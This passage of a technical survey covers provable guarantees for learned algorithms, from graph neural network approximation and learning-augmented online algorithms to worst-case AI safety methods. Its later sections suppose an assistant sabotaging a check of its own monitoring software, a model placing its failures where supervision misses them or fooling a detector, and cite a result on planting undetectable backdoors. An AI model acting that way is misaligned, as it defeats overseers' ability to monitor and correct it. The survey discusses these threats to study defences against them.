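|---|---|---|---|
| Dominating set: every point is chosen or next to a chosen one | 4 | 12 | D + 1 |
| Vertex cover: every link touches a chosen point | 6 | 12 | 2 |
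| Matching: as many links as possible with no shared endpoint | 6 | 0 | none |

For dominating set, the network guarantees no better ratio than choosing every point. If each point's input also includes one of two colours, assigned so that every point has a neighbour of the other colour, this can break the symmetry, and the best ratio becomes (D + 1)/2 for both dominating set and matching.

Sato and colleagues say that a network solves a problem if suitable weights exist. Their negative results therefore apply to every trained network of this type, but their positive results do not show that training finds those weights.

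Yau, Karalias and colleagues (2023) avoid the symmetry in *Are Graph Neural Networks Optimal Approximation Algorithms?* by starting from random vectors, and they let the number of updates grow with the problem's size. One example is Max-Cut, which divides the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A classical method gives each point a vector of length 1 and repeatedly pushes it away from the sum of its neighbours' vectors. It then groups the points by which side of a random plane through the origin their vectors fall on. With well-optimised vectors, the expected cut is at least 0.878 of the maximum, a ratio of 1.14.

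Yau and colleagues designed OptGNN, a network that replaces each fixed update with a learnable one. They proved that some setting of its weights solves the vector problem to within any chosen error, both for Max-Cut and for the wider class of problems where the goal is to satisfy as many constraints as possible. If the Unique Games Conjecture about the difficulty of approximation is true, no polynomial-time algorithm has a better ratio for these problems than this vector method.

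The theorem requires on the order of Φ⁴/ε⁴ layers, where Φ is the size of the problem's description and ε is the error. For Max-Cut with 1,000 links, Φ is about 4,000, so an error of 0.1 requires on the order of 10^18 layers. The theorem also requires vectors about as long as the description. The networks in the experiments used shorter vectors, for which the vector problem is itself hard to solve.

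A separate result shows that, with enough training problems, the weights that minimise the average training loss have nearly the same expected loss on new problems from the same distribution. For the same example, the result requires more than 10^25 training problems. It also assumes that training finds the minimising weights, and Yau and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain why gradient training works in practice. Even exactly minimising an average would not guarantee a ratio on every graph, so the trained network has no proven worst-case ratio.

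OptGNN can still provide a guarantee for an individual problem instance, because its vectors also yield an upper bound on the optimum. If the network finds a cut of 650 links and the bound is 700, the optimum for that graph is at most 1.08 times the cut found, regardless of how well the network was trained. On random graphs with 100 points and 1,000 links, the bounds differed by about 20 from those of a standard solver and took 0.02 seconds to compute, compared with 0.5 seconds for the solver.

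In the Max-Cut experiments, OptGNN's average cut on one set of random graphs with 400 to 500 points was 2,198, compared with 2,208 for the commercial solver Gurobi in a similar time. OptGNN did worse at choosing true-or-false values to satisfy as many of 400 conditions as possible, leaving 4.5 unsatisfied on average, while WalkSAT, a classic local search method, left 0.9 in about the same time.

More recent work also builds known algorithms into networks. Qian, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Approximate Uniform Facility Location via Graph Neural Networks*, study where to open facilities so that customers are close to one, when each facility costs the same to open. They report a network with a provable approximation guarantee that also beats standard approximation algorithms in experiments. *Graph neural networks and the energetic cavity method for combinatorial optimization*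 (2026) describes a network that already carries out the min-sum algorithm before any training. This gives training a good starting point, but it provides no general ratio because min-sum is a heuristic. The paper also cautions that neural methods can find worse solutions than very simple conventional ones while using considerably more computing power.

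## Combining a learned policy with an algorithm that has a proven ratio

Tuning the knapsack rule was safe because every available setting had a ratio of 2. A learned policy that makes the decisions itself has no such guarantee. "Learning-augmented algorithms" provide one by combining the policy with an algorithm whose competitive ratio is known. In most of these problems, decisions come up one at a time, and the result is compared with the best solution possible with full knowledge of the future.

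The combined algorithm has two worst-case ratios. Its consistency is the worst ratio over all cases in which the learned advice is right, and its robustness is the worst ratio over all cases, whether or not the advice is right.

### Ski rental

A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 10, but does not know how long the season will last. A skier who knew would pay the smaller of 10 and the number of days. Without advice, the best deterministic rule is to rent for nine days and buy on day 10. If the season ends before day 10, the skier has paid the minimum. Otherwise, the skier pays 9 + 10 = 19 when the optimum is 10, a ratio of 1.9.

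If a learned model forecasts the length of the season, the skier can use a rule that Purohit, Svitkina and Kumar proposed in 2018. It has a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust in the forecast. If b is the purchase price, the skier buys on day λb when the forecast is at least b days and on day b/λ when it is shorter, both rounded up. For b = 10 and λ = 0.5, these are days 5 and 20.

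| Forecast | Buys on | Worst ratio, forecast right | Worst ratio, forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days or more | Day 5 | 14/10 = 1.4 | 14/5 = 2.8 (season ends on day 5) |
| Under 10 days | Day 20 | 1 | 29/10 = 2.9 (season lasts 20 days or more) |

The rule therefore has consistency 1.4 and robustness 2.9, within the general bounds of 1 + λ = 1.5 and 1 + 1/λ = 3. Buying on day λb costs at most λb + b, which is 1 + λ times the optimum in a long season. If the season ends on the day of purchase, the optimum is about λb, and the ratio rises to 1 + 1/λ. If the forecast wrongly predicts a short season, the skier pays at most b/λ + b when the optimum is b, so the ratio is again at most 1 + 1/λ.

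No deterministic rule has a better trade-off when b is large. Li, Christianson and Li (2025), in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, credit Wei and Zhang with proving that a rule with consistency 1 + λ has robustness of at least 1 + 1/λ in the limit. To see why, suppose the forecast is for a very long season. A rule with consistency 1 + λ must buy by day λb + 1, because any later purchase would cost more than (1 + λ)b. If the season ends on the day it buys, the ratio is at least (1 + λ)b/(λb + 1), and buying earlier makes it worse. For λ = 0.5, this is 2.994 when b = 1,000 but only 2.5 when b = 10, so there is some room to improve on the limiting bound of 3 when the price is low. As λ approaches 0, consistency approaches 1 and robustness grows without limit.

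Choosing the purchase day at random improves both figures on average. Without advice, the best expected ratio is about 1.58 for large b. With robustness 3, the best consistency is about 1.22, compared with 1.5 for a deterministic rule.

### Forecasts that are nearly right or usually right

Consistency and robustness are worst cases over all forecasts, so a rule can do well on both and still do worse than necessary on some of them. After a forecast of under 10 days, buying on day 10 instead of day 20 costs the same if the forecast is right, and lowers the worst ratio from 2.9 to 1.9. Li, Christianson and Li designed a rule that also changes the purchase day for forecasts slightly above the purchase price. For these, it buys on the day after the season is forecast to end, so it never buys if the forecast is correct.

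| Forecast | Original rule: right / wrong | Prediction-specific rule: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 days | Day 20: 1 / 2.9 | Day 10: 1 / 1.9 |
| 10 days | Day 5: 1.4 / 2.8 | Day 11: 1 / 2.0 |
| 14 days | Day 5: 1.4 / 2.8 | Day 15: 1.4 / 2.4 |
| 15 days or more | Day 5: 1.4 / 2.8 | Day 5: 1.4 / 2.8 |

They proved that, for large b, no rule improves on either figure for any forecast without making the other worse.

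The new rule can be more sensitive to small errors. If the forecast is 10 days and the season lasts 11, the skier buys on the last day and pays 20, a ratio of 2. The original rule pays 14. Its ratio also has a bound that grows gradually with the error, which Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, give as

1 + λ + (error in days) / ((1 − λ) · optimum).

For this one-day error, the bound is 1.7. The field calls a bound of this kind smoothness.

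Some algorithms with the best possible trade-off have no smoothness. Benomar and Perchet (2025), in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, study the search for a target on an infinite line when its direction and distance are unknown. The best deterministic search without advice walks at most nine times the distance to the target. With a forecast of the target's position, a known algorithm achieves consistency 3 and keeps robustness 9. However, its searcher turns round exactly at the forecast position, so if the target is one pace further on, the searcher walks back past the start, explores the other side and returns, and the ratio is close to 9.

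Benomar and Perchet address this brittleness by extending the forecast distance by a random amount. In one setting, this raises the expected ratio for a correct forecast to at most 4, a target 1% beyond the forecast position adds at most 0.24, and robustness stays at 9. For a currency-trading problem, they cite a proof that every algorithm with the best trade-off between consistency and robustness is brittle in this way, so a smooth algorithm must give up some of one or the other.

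A forecaster may also have a known accuracy. Suppose the forecast "at least 10 days" is right with probability at least 1 − δ, and nothing else about the distribution of seasons is known. The distributionally robust competitive ratio is the expected ratio under the worst distribution that fits this description. Yoshinaga and Kawase (2026), in *Analyzing the effect of prediction accuracy on the distributionally-robust competitive ratio*, build on a formula by Sun and colleagues:

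(1 − δ) · consistency + δ · robustness.

If the forecast is right 90% of the time, buying on day 5 gives an average ratio of 0.9 × 1.4 + 0.1 × 2.8 = 1.54. Ignoring the forecast gives 1.9, so following it is better if it is right more than 64% of the time.

Yoshinaga and Kawase proved that the best achievable value is a concave function of δ, so the first percentage point of accuracy lost from a perfect forecast does at least as much damage as any later one. They also showed how to compute the minimum accuracy a forecast needs to help at all in ski rental. These figures depend on the forecaster staying as accurate as stated. A change in the climate could invalidate them, but the robustness of 2.8 would still hold.

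### Moving to the trusted algorithm during a run

A simple way to combine two algorithms is to toss a coin at the start and follow one of them throughout, but the result is not robust when costs have no upper limit. A skier who fully trusts a forecast of a short season never buys, and pays 1,000 if the season lasts 1,000 days. Tossing a fair coin between that policy and buying on day 10 costs 509.5 on average, about 51 times the optimum.

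A better approach is to follow the learned policy only while the accumulated cost leaves room to recover. Let C be the cost so far, and let B be what the trusted algorithm would have paid on the same inputs, including the current step. Let m be the most the current step can cost, and D the most it can cost to move into the situation the trusted algorithm would now be in. Choose a tolerance ρ and a starting allowance K. At each step, follow the learned policy if

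C + m + D ≤ (1 + ρ)B + K,

and otherwise move to the trusted algorithm for good. At the time of the move, the cost so far plus D is at most (1 + ρ)B + K. From then on, the combination pays exactly what the trusted algorithm pays. The total is therefore at most 1 + ρ times the trusted algorithm's total, plus K. If the trusted algorithm has ratio r, the combination has ratio (1 + ρ)r, apart from the constant K.

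For example, suppose the trusted algorithm costs 1 per step, with m = 2, D = 8, ρ = 0.2 and K = 50. A learned policy that costs 2 per step stays in control for 52 steps. The total cost over 1,000 steps is 104 + 8 + 948 = 1,060, which is within the limit of 1,250. A learned policy that costs 0.5 per step stays in control throughout, for a total cost of 500.

Ski rental fits the same pattern. Early in the season, the trusted rule costs only 1 a day. If the limit is 2.8 times that rule's total cost so far, with no starting allowance, the skier can first afford to buy on day 5, when the skier's total would be 14 and the limit is 5 × 2.8 = 14. The rule with λ = 0.5 also buys on day 5.

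The example also shows why consistency is not automatic. In a long season, the best policy buys on day 1, which at first looks much worse than the trusted rule's cost of 1. Any limit strict enough to stop a bad policy early will also delay a good one that invests early.

Switching costs make this harder. In caching, a fast store holds k pages and each request for a missing page costs 1. The learned policy and the trusted algorithm may hold entirely different pages, so D can be as large as k. If the store holds 100 pages, the learned policy needs an allowance of more than 100 before it may take its first step. A combination that switches back and forth may incur a cost of D with each switch. Zhao and colleagues caution that monitoring costs does not by itself produce a competitive ratio. The analysis must also account for the cost of moving between the two algorithms' situations.

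### When choices are final

In online matching, decisions cannot be reversed. For example, suppose a website can show each of its adverts only once. When a visitor arrives, it must immediately show an advert that the visitor accepts, or show none. If the learned policy uses an advert that a later visitor needs, switching to the trusted algorithm does not make that advert available again.

The combination must therefore allow for the loss in advance. Suppose each advert has a fixed value. Let V be the value earned so far, W the value the trusted algorithm would have earned, and L the total value of adverts that the combination has used but the trusted algorithm would still have. The combination accepts the learned policy's choice only if, afterwards,

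V ≥ q(W + L),

where q is a chosen fraction. Otherwise it copies the trusted algorithm, or shows nothing if that advert has gone. Copying preserves the inequality. If the advert is available, V and W rise by the same amount. If it has gone, its value moves from L to W, so their sum does not change. The final value is then at least q times what the trusted algorithm would have earned.

Suppose advert A is worth 3, advert B is worth 2, and the first visitor accepts either. The trusted algorithm would show A, while the learned policy shows B to save A for later. Then V = 2, W = 3 and L = 2, so the rule permits showing B only if q is at most 0.4. If the next visitor accepts only B, the trusted algorithm earns 5 in total and the combination earns 2. If both had already earned 100 from earlier visitors, the rule would permit the same choice for any q up to 0.97.

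The best possible algorithm without advice earns at least 63% of the optimum on average, the same share greedy selection guarantees. With q = 0.8, the combination guarantees 51%, a ratio of 1.98.

Because matching earns value instead of incurring costs, a single coin toss also gives some robustness here. According to *Learning-Augmented Online Bipartite Fractional Matching* (2025), a fair coin between the advice and the best trusted algorithm earns 82% of the optimum if the advice is right and 32% otherwise. More careful combinations can do better. Jin and Ma (2022), in *Online Bipartite Matching with Advice*, study a version with two batches of visitors, in which the advice recommends a matching for the first batch. If R is the guaranteed share of the optimum and C is the share when the advice is right, the best possible trade-off is

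√(1 − R) + √(1 − C) = 1, for R up to 3/4.

At R = 0.64, C is 0.84, whereas choosing at random between the advice and an algorithm that guarantees 3/4 would give a C of only 0.79.

*Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (Dallot, Emek and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that, at every step, takes the suggested action with probability τ and otherwise acts as the trusted algorithm would. This method works with almost any trusted algorithm and doesn't require measuring how wrong a suggestion is. For a cache of 100 pages and τ = 0.5, its consistency is 4 and its robustness is 20.7, while the bound for the trusted algorithm alone is 10.4.

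The method is less impressive for matching adverts of equal value. With τ = 0.2, it guarantees 69% of the optimum when the suggestions are right and 55% otherwise. A single coin toss at the start can guarantee 86% when they are right and the same 55% otherwise, by the figures in *Learning-Augmented Online Bipartite Fractional Matching*. However, Dallot and colleagues' guarantees apply to every stretch of a run and to any share of bad suggestions. These guarantees assume that each suggestion is bad independently with a fixed probability, though an adversary chooses what the bad ones are. The model does not distinguish slightly bad suggestions from disastrous ones.

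### When actions change what comes next

A caching program can calculate how well the trusted algorithm would have performed because the program's own choices do not affect the requests. This is harder in a Markov decision process, where an action changes the later states and the learner observes only the path it took. The two main results for this setting handle this difficulty in different ways.

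*Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?* (Golowich and Moitra, 2021) studies a learner that restarts after every H steps, with a finite number of states S and actions A and rewards between 0 and 1. The advice is a prediction of the optimal action values, meaning the total reward from taking each action and then acting optimally. The paper bounds regret instead of a ratio.

The type of error in the advice matters more than the number of errors. Suppose one of 1,000 actions earns slightly more than the rest, and the advice assigns all of them the lower value. The advice is wrong about only one action but gives no information about which is best. If the advice instead overrates one poor action and is otherwise exact, the learner tries that action, gets a poor result and switches to another. When the learner has only a fixed set of past data, overrated actions are the more harmful error because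 it cannot test them.

Golowich and Moitra therefore assume that good advice never underrates the best action in any state. They call such advice a distillation, and also treat an approximate version. Write F for the number of cases in which the advice makes a wrong action look at least as good as the best one, or overrates the best action itself. Leaving out constants, logarithms and powers of H, the regret over T steps is of order

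√(λSAT) + √(FT) with good advice, and √(SAT/λ) with any advice.

Here λ controls how much the learner explores before it relies on the advice. This exploration protects the learner when the advice underrates the best action.

In a problem with one state, one step, 1,000 actions and a million rounds, the regret bound for a learner without advice is about 32,000. With λ = 0.01 and F = 5, good advice lowers the bound about sixfold, to 5,400, but arbitrary advice can raise it tenfold, to 316,000.

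For longer tasks, the powers of H make the bounds very loose. With ten states, two actions and ten steps per episode, the bound for arbitrary advice is informative only after more than 200 billion steps. Golowich and Moitra did not try to optimise the dependence on H. The restarts also rule out permanent mistakes like the one in the problem of the two doors.

Li, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Black-Box Advice*, consider a single run of T steps with no restarts, in an environment that may change over time. They compare expected cost with that of the optimal policy, so their guarantees are ratios. The trusted algorithm is a baseline policy with ratio r. The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

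- Costs are positive and change only gradually with the state and action.
- The baseline recovers from disturbances. If it starts from two slightly different situations, the differences between the resulting paths, added over all later steps, stay within a fixed multiple of the initial difference.
- The learned policy picks the action with the lowest predicted total cost, and this prediction changes gradually with the action.

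The recovery assumption, which replaces the switching cost D, is that a departure from the baseline has a limited effect on everything afterwards. The two-door problem violates this assumption because paths through different doors never rejoin.

The algorithm takes the learned policy's action and moves it towards the baseline's until the two are within a permitted distance. In the simplest version, it always chooses the action a fixed share s of the way from the baseline's action to the learned one. If G is the size of the action space, consistency is 1 + (1 − s)G and robustness is r + sG, both up to constant factors. Li, Ren and colleagues proved that this version cannot do substantially better on both. Their result covers only this way of mixing actions, so other methods that use only the suggested actions might still do better.

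A second version also uses the predicted costs to adjust the permitted distance. Suppose the learned policy predicts a remaining cost of 20, and the next action costs 3. If the prediction is then 17, it was accurate. If it is 19, there is an unexpected cost of 2. The algorithm adds up these surprises and sets

permitted distance = distance between the two actions − (β/L) · total surprise,

or zero if this is negative. L limits how fast the predicted cost changes with the action, and β sets how quickly trust declines. With actions 4 apart, β = 0.5 and L = 1, a total surprise of 2 reduces the permitted distance to 3, and a total of 8 returns control to the baseline. Bad luck also counts as surprise, because separating it from error would require the environment's transition probabilities.

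For a suitable β, the theorem gives consistency 1 and robustness r plus a term that vanishes as T grows. The ski-rental lower bound rules out a comparable result for that problem, because one purchase determines most of the cost. In this setting, recovery limits the damage from each step, so briefly following bad advice has little effect on the ratio over a long run.

### Which tasks meet the requirements

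All these methods need a trusted fallback, and those that stop relying on the learned policy during a run also need a measure of performance that the program can compute as it goes. Both are available in caching and in power management, where a device chooses when to sleep without knowing how long it will stay idle. On idle periods recorded from a smartphone, Li, Christianson and Li's randomised rule had a lower average ratio than the other methods they tested, except when the forecasts were very accurate and following them blindly did better.

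A good fallback can be hard to find even for a well-defined problem. When an advert's value depends on the visitor who sees it, an algorithm that always earns at least half the optimum was known for decades. *Edge-Weighted Online Bipartite Matching* (2020) raised the guarantee to 50.86%, after thirty years of research on online matching.

Many open-ended tasks can fall back on current practice, such as an existing program or a human expert, but have no proof of how far it falls short of the optimum. The switching rule still works, but it guarantees only that the combination's cost is at most 1 + ρ times that of current practice, plus the allowance K. This guarantee requires a way to compute what current practice would have cost.

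The cost requirement excludes more tasks. A program that rewrites software for speed can measure running time after each change and undo the change if the software gets slower, but a security flaw may cause no measurable loss until an attacker finds it. The results of advice on a career or research plan may not appear for years. Zhao and colleagues note that an error revealed late can support an analysis afterwards but cannot guide the algorithm during the run. They add that free-form text has no standard measure of error, so output from a language model needs a task-specific measure and a new proof before any of these theorems applies.

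A learned reward model could score each step, and the original model could serve as the baseline, much as in methods that keep a policy near a reference. The switching rule would then limit the loss in that score, which may not reflect the harm that users care about.

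## Guarantees that cover every input

Limiting a policy's total cost is not enough when a single failure would be unacceptable. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) are working towards training methods that provably make a model honest in all but a small share ε of cases. They note that standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as random, but in the worst case an advanced model could control in which cases they occur.

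Suppose an assistant handles ten million requests a day, and one of them asks it to check the software that monitors it. If the assistant sabotages this check and handles every other request well, it fails on one request in ten million. A guarantee with ε equal to one in a million allows that failure and nine others the same day.

An every-input guarantee rules out failure on every input in a stated set. If a policy always responds to the same input in the same way, a failure rate of at most ε provides this guarantee only if ε is smaller than the probability of the least likely input in the set. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible prompts of ten tokens, so ε would have to be below 10^−47.

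UK AISI mentions the simple approach of averaging over many outputs, so that no single response takes effect. If five answers are each wrong with probability 0.01, independently, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 cases. But if the model recognises the monitoring check and chooses to fail there, all five answers fail together. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of research problems, includes the open question of how to restrict what a system can do in the remaining fraction ε of cases.

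### What testing can prove

A policy that fails each test independently with probability 3/n passes n tests in a row about 5% of the time. After n tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A thousand such tests give a bound of 0.3%, and a bound of one in a million requires about three million tests. A single failure among the n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

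The bound assumes that the tests are random draws from the distribution the policy will face in use. If the distributions differ, but no input is more than W times as common in use as in testing, the bound becomes 3W/n. W can be very large if a user finds one harmful prompt and sends it repeatedly.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without intervention, which suggests that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. This evidence is weak, since a car with exactly that failure rate would pass the test 37% of the time. They add that the conclusion might stop holding if human drivers became more aggressive around such cars. They also note that ChatGPT was evaluated for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

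### Training against the worst environment

Training methods can search for inputs that cause failures instead of relying on random sampling to include them. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study policies that guide a mouse to cheese in mazes. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner during training, so a policy that always goes to the corner does almost as well as one that goes to the cheese. When the cheese is elsewhere, the corner-seeking policy still navigates competently but goes to the wrong place, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.

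Ordinary training maximises average value over a fixed distribution of mazes. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. The corner-seeking policy's average value is then at most 0.01 below the best policy's, so a training run that gets within 0.01 of the best average may return it. If the cheese is never in the corner after deployment, the same policy may lose all the available value.

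Minimax regret training instead minimises the largest suboptimality in any maze:

minimise over policies π: max over mazes θ of [best value in θ − value of π in θ].

In the name, "regret" means the loss of a single policy. A policy that sees the whole maze can act optimally in every maze, so the smallest possible maximum loss is 0. A policy within ε of this minimum loses at most ε in every maze, and therefore on average under any distribution of mazes. The corner-seeking policy has a maximum loss of 1, so it does not meet this bound for any ε below 1.

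In practice, training is a game between the policy and an adversary that chooses the mazes. The guarantee holds near an equilibrium, where the policy's worst-case loss is almost as low as possible, but the theorem doesn't ensure that training reaches one. If the policy's loss in the mazes the adversary finds is at most ε and within δ of its largest loss in any maze, then its loss in every maze is at most ε + δ.

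Minimising the worst suboptimality works better than maximising the worst value. If one maze has no route to the cheese, every policy has a worst value of 0, so maximising the worst value cannot distinguish between policies. Every policy also has a suboptimality of 0 in that maze, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing it.

The guarantee covers only the environments that training can reach, and it requires the reward to be correct in the rare ones. If the policy cannot tell which environment it is in, the bound also includes the smallest worst-case loss that any policy can achieve, which adversarial training cannot reduce. In the example of two identical doors that lead to rooms with no exit, that loss is half the achievable reward.

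Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds. The cheese was usually in the corner in the first and on a dish in the second. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests, and a policy trained where keys were scarce could learn to collect more keys than it needed. The researchers varied the share of revealing levels, in which the true goal and the proxy require different behaviour, from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

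With random sampling of levels, policies generalised correctly only when revealing levels made up about 10% of training in the corner and key worlds, and about 1% in the dish world. One adversary stored levels with high estimated loss and replayed them, and another also edited the stored levels to make similar ones. In the corner world, every adversarial method succeeded with 1% revealing levels. When the editing adversary could compute the best possible return exactly, it remained robust in all three worlds at every nonzero share of revealing levels tested.

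The best possible return in a level can rarely be computed exactly, so a practical version uses the highest return seen so far in that level as an estimate. This can hide failures. If the policy has never opened a chest in some level, its highest and latest returns are both 0, so the estimated loss is also 0. In the key world, the editing adversary did worse than random sampling when it used this estimate. When training started with no revealing levels, the adversary could help only if its edits could create some.

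### Proof by bound propagation

A verifier can cover infinitely many inputs at once by calculating with ranges instead of individual values. Consider a controller that reads a sensor value x and computes

h₁ = max(0, x + 1), h₂ = max(0, x − 1), y = h₁ − h₂.

The controller brakes if y is above 0.5. Suppose the true reading is 1 and interference can shift it by up to 0.5, so x lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Then h₁ lies between 1.5 and 2.5, and h₂ between 0 and 0.5. The output y is therefore at least 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, which proves that the controller brakes for every x in the range.

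If interference can shift the reading by up to 1, x lies between 0 and 2. Then h₁ is between 1 and 3 and h₂ is between 0 and 1, so the calculation shows only that y is at least 0, although its true minimum is 1. The bound is loose because it combines the lowest h₁, which occurs at x = 0, with the highest h₂, which occurs at x = 2.

Splitting the range fixes this. For x between 0 and 1, h₁ is at least 1 and h₂ is 0. For x between 1 and 2, h₁ is at least 2 and h₂ is at most 1. In both halves y is at least 1, so the proof succeeds. But if a network has 20 inputs and the verifier halves every range, it has to check about a million boxes.

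Another method bounds h₁ and h₂ with formulas in x instead of fixed ranges. When x is between 0 and 2, h₁ equals x + 1 and h₂ is at most x/2, so y = h₁ − h₂ is at least x + 1 − x/2 = 1 + x/2, which is at least 1. Modern verifiers combine linear bounds like these with splitting.

### Certified returns for policies

A policy acts many times, and one changed observation can alter everything that follows. Two methods from 2021 certify a policy's total reward by adding random noise to its observations. This helps because a slightly shifted observation looks much like the original once noise is added to both.

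*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) first certifies single actions. It averages each action's estimated value over noise of standard deviation σ and rescales the averages to lie between 0 and 1. If the best two actions have averages q₁ and q₂, an attacker cannot alter the choice with any change to the observation smaller than

(σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1, q₁ = 0.9 and q₂ = 0.5, this is 0.064. The limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change. Spread over 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, it permits each pixel to move by about a sixth of one step on a 256-level grey scale.

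For larger changes, one version of CROP follows every action the attacker could cause and takes the lowest total reward among the resulting runs. Ten steps with two possible actions each give 1,024 runs, and these runs cover every outcome only if the environment is deterministic.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the search. Let p be the probability that the noisy policy reaches a target return when nobody interferes. An attacker can adapt to events during the run, but the combined Euclidean length of all changes to the observations is at most B. The policy still reaches the target with probability at least

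Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

For p = 0.99, this is 91% when B equals σ and 63% when B is twice σ. More noise shrinks the second term but usually also lowers p. The certificate covers every attack within the budget, but it averages over the noise and the environment's randomness. The designer also has to estimate p from sample runs.

### Hardness and scale

Each unit in the braking network is either off, with output 0, or on, with output equal to its input. Once a verifier fixes this choice for every unit, the network is linear and an exact check is easy. But the number of on/off patterns doubles with each unit, so 300 units have about 10^90. Katz and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether any input in a given region violates a given property is NP-complete for networks of this type. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide this in polynomial time for all such networks.

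The result concerns the hardest networks, and a good solver can often discard most patterns without examining them. Katz and colleagues applied their solver to 300-unit networks from an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. By 2025, the benchmarks in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for network verifiers, included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters and some small vision transformers.

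Size alone is a poor measure of this progress. A typical image task is to check whether any small change to one given picture can alter the label, so a successful proof covers only that picture and small changes to it. A language model's dangerous inputs do not lie within a small distance of a known prompt, and there is no formula for checking a property such as honesty. UK AISI judges that full formal verification may be too hard to achieve realistically.

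### Triggers that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, if secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can add a hidden trigger to any classifier. Someone who can only query the altered classifier cannot efficiently distinguish it from the original or find an input on which the two differ. For one simple type of network, the trigger stays hidden even from someone who sees all the weights and the training data. That result assumes the hardness of continuous learning with errors, a problem about noisy equations that cryptographers connect to hard lattice problems.

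The theorem concerns deliberate sabotage and is not evidence that ordinary training produces such triggers. But when the trainer is untrusted, a search that finds no trigger does not prove that the network is safe. A buyer could instead accept only networks that come with a proof of the required property. The theorem does not rule this out, because an honest trainer can design the network to make the proof easier, but requiring a proof brings back the problem of scale.

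### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Low-probability estimation falls between testing and proof. It uses a model's internal structure to estimate the chance of an output too rare to observe. UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* motivates this approach with the concern that a system trying to subvert supervision may misbehave only in the very rare cases that supervision will predictably miss.

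In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared two ways to estimate how often a model's top choice would be a chosen token, for a given distribution of inputs. The models were small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with one to four layers.

Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, draws them more often than normal and corrects for the excess. Suppose a trigger occurs once in a million inputs, and the search raises its share to 10%. Each hit then counts as 0.00001 of an occurrence. A hundred hits in 1,000 samples give the correct estimate of one in a million, while 1,000 ordinary samples would almost certainly contain no hit. But if the search never finds the trigger, the estimate is zero.

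Activation extrapolation works with the numbers inside the network. One version splits the internal state for each input into two parts and recombines them across inputs, so 1,000 inputs yield a million combinations. It can therefore detect a possible output that no sampled input produced. However, it treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be. In Wu and Hilton's tests, importance sampling gave better estimates overall, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling.

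Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, examined probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and that the recombination method tended to overestimate. Their alternative moves towards the rare event in stages. If a tenth of the internal states pass each of six successive thresholds, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method had smaller errors than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equal errors on the two-layer model. If underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better because it tended to overestimate, which may make it the better choice for a safety audit.

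None of these estimates is an upper bound. The staged method would be unbiased if it sampled the true distribution of internal states, but it uses a fitted approximation, and the theory does not bound the resulting error. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* estimates how often rare outputs occur in a fixed scenario and does not show how the model would act in others.

The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit where Wu and Hilton did their work, hopes to use such estimates in training. Its plan, described in *Competing with sampling* (2025), resembles minimax regret. An adversary adjusts the input distribution to make catastrophic outputs more likely, and training adjusts the model to make them less likely. The plan needs an efficient way to estimate very small probabilities and a detector that recognises catastrophic outputs, but a model smarter than the detector might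 fool it.

Knowing the structure of a catastrophe could provide that estimate. If a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with probability one in a million, its probability is 10^−18. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while observing the events together would take about 10^18. Independence is hard to establish, because a model that plans a failure would make the events occur together.

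According to *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by Hilton, the team has since moved from transformers to simpler models. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) replaces sampling with a calculation that passes a description of the distribution of values through the network, layer by layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this calculation was in some cases more than 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage grew as events became rarer. These networks had random weights and normally distributed inputs. Training creates structure that random weights lack, so the result does not yet carry over to trained models in general.

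### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to build the whole safety argument around a proof. They call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee from three components, each of which can be weaker or stronger:

| Component | Task | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predict the effects of the AI's outputs | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model proved to be a sound simplification of physical laws |
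| Safety specification | Define which effects are acceptable | The intuitions of human judges | Formal rules for a comprehensive set of harms |
| Verifier | Show that the AI meets the specification in the model | Informal testing | A proof that people can read and check |

In one example, an AI screens orders for synthetic DNA. The world model relates molecular structures to disease, and the specification requires the AI to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen. The verifier must show that the risk from each accepted sequence stays below a conservative bound.

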